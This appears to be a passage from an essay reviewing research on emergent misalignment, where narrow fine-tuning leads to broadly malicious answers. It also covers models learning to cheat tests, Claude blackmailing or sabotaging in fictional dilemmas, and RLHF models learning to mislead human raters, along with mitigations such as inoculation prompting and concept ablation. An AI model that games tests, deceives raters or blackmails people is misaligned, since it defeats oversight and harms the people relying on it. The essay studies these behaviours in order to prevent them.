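In another 2025 study, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they kept the same flawed code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

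*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that a model trained to write bad code can become generally malicious because the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. They could train a model to give bad advice on only one subject by penalising changes in its answers on others. But the general solution had a lower loss for a weight change of the same size, and was more stable when they disturbed the weights. This resembles the tendency of image classifiers to rely on available features. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and argument already has some representation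 of a malicious speaker, and strengthening it may be an easy way to produce bad advice on any subject.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without such a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. No schedule produced a model with a similar or lower loss and markedly better behaviour elsewhere. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated questions.

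On this evidence, a general tendency to give harmful answers lowered the training loss. The remarks about enslaving humans did not, since no training example contained them. They became more common because they depend on some of the same internal features as the general tendency. A narrower tendency would also have lowered the loss, so the data did not require the general one.

Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even when the training data is harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences. Models trained on a set of aesthetic preferences gave 918 coherent answers to general questions, of which 54 (5.9 per cent) were misaligned. The rate was 4.5 per cent for a set of scatological preferences. Another group had measured about 4 per cent after training on insecure code.

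One explanation is that any fine-tuning on unusual data erodes a model's earlier safety training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, provide some evidence against this. They found emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for recorder solos played out of tune, but not after training it to express popular tastes in the same format. However, the popular tastes were probably closer to what the model would have said anyway, so training on them may have changed it less. A fairer control would use two runs that changed the model by the same amount.

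### Honest answers that increased cheating

If an engineer removed every bad answer from the training data, the model might still learn from how it reached the good ones. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using programming problems that each came with a few tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that case specially, which counted as cheating.

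The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests at any cost, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They then sampled up to ten solutions for each problem and kept only the honest ones, which they checked with a language model and by hand, leaving 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. In a control run that kept the instruction in the training examples, cheating became less common, as expected from training on honest solutions. Both runs used the same solutions, so the change in the prompt must have caused the difference.

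The change most likely came through the reasoning that preceded each solution. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, about a third stated an intention to pass them, and a fifth noted that a test was wrong. The instruction made such remarks predictable, so the model had to change to predict them without it. Supervised training gives credit to every token of an example, as GRPO does to every token of a successful response, so it strengthened the remarks as well as the honest code. Thinking about the tests lowered the training loss, and cheating increased because a model that thinks more about passing tests is more likely to do whatever passes them.

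Subliminal learning probably played some part, since GPT-4o-mini was trained on its own output. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In all of them, cheating ended higher than it did after training with the instruction in place, so subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect.

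This study did not include a model trained on the solutions alone, without the reasoning, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributed. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also pointed out that training on written reasoning makes the model more likely to write such reasoning, but need not strengthen the computation that originally produced it. This is because the gradient favours whatever change would most easily make the same words more likely.

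### Taking away a trait's contribution

Inoculation prompting tries to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait by asking for that trait in the training prompts and leaving the request out afterwards. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and used them in other conversations. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

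The error signal helps explain this. Suppose the model would give a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. The push towards Spanish is proportional to the total probability the model gives to other words, so the instruction reduces it from 0.99 to 0.01. This is a useful form of gradient starvation, with the prompt in place of the blue cloth. Azarbal and colleagues did the opposite by removing an instruction that explained the reasoning, so training had to change the weights to account for it.

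The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Starting the training examples with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, cheating and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt of similar length and wording that did not mention the code's flaws had no such effect, so the prompt's meaning matters, not just the presence of extra words.

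In a further test, the researchers taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals that began with "You are Bob". This was about as effective as the direct instruction at keeping the model from learning to answer in Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, an assistant who wrote in capitals.

These experiments come close to testing what made a trait grow. They leave the answers unchanged but remove most of the benefit of acquiring the trait in the weights. If the trait then fails to grow, that benefit was probably why it grew before. But the prompt is also a cue, so the model may learn to show the trait only when something similar appears. Some system prompts about writing code could still bring out general misalignment in inoculated models. GPT-4.1 also learned to write in capital letters less strongly when it was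 instructed to speak Spanish, an effect the instruction was not meant to have.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) instead intervened inside the model, using a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They looked for directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to an unwanted concept, and blocked activity along those directions throughout fine-tuning. By the chain rule, a path to the loss that runs through a blocked direction contributes nothing to the gradient, so training can't strengthen the concept through that path. They removed the block after training. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, this method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at their training task.

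The model could fit the narrow data about as well with the concept blocked, so the concept was not necessary for a low loss, a question the inoculation experiments leave open. The concept still helped reduce the loss in ordinary training, much as the blue cloth does for a network that could have used the gills alone. The method depends on someone recognising the right directions, and an unwanted trait that uses other directions could still grow.

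### Training that stays narrow

Traits often fail to spread when engineers want them to. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

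They then generated new answers with extra instructions encouraging the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. Results were similar with equal numbers of examples. As in the experiment with honest code, the reasons in the training text mattered as well as the action.

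Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the improved examples. The advice conversations also gave better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Their success depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

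Training on test-like dilemmas produced a narrower change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

The same mechanism may produce both the broad and the narrow results. Insecure code was unlike anything GPT-4o would normally write for a user, so a general change could reduce a large error. Claude already resisted temptation in most of the dilemmas, and the first set of examples were ordinary answers from a Claude model, so these data may have left little error that a change of character could reduce. If so, how far a trait spreads depends on how much the model must change to fit the data, and on whether its existing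 features allow it to do so through a general change.

### A test for selected deception

Training may have selected a model's misleading answers because they misled people or because of something that came with them, such as a confident tone. To find out which, researchers could train the model twice from the same starting point. The only difference would be that raters make their usual mistakes in one run and don't fall for the misleading answers in the other.

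The comparison between the runs depends on how the second one removes the mistake. Suppose raters normally approve half of the answers to a question, but 70 per cent of those that include a certain falsehood they can't detect. The falsehood then raises approval by 20 points. If better-informed raters approved only 10 per cent of such answers, it would lower approval by 40 points, and might become rarer in the second run because they punished it. A cleaner comparison would give each misleading answer the approval it would have received without the falsehood but with the same tone, length and format. The falsehood would then have no effect on approval. If it still spread, it would be a free rider, and any further spread in the first run would be due to its effect on the raters.

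Even that would not show whether training selected for misleading raters or for one phrase that happened to mislead them. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with raters who have different blind spots. If the model learned to exploit whichever blind spot its raters had, including on questions that required new wording, a general tendency to mislead would be the better explanation.

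Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that after training from human feedback, a model's wrong answers to questions about long texts were 24 percentage points more likely to convince people who had only a few minutes to check them. But this compares a model before and after training, so a more confident tone could have produced the increase without any selection for the false content.

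*Steering RL Training* has a control closer to the one needed. It compares ways to stop a model from exploiting a loophole that lets it earn reward without doing the task properly. One baseline run uses the same kind of reinforcement learning in an environment without the loophole. A successful method should produce no more cheating than that run and perform at least as well. Comparing ordinary training with and without the loophole shows how much cheating arose because it was rewarded. To study deception this way, researchers would replace the loophole with a rater's false belief and correct that belief in the baseline.
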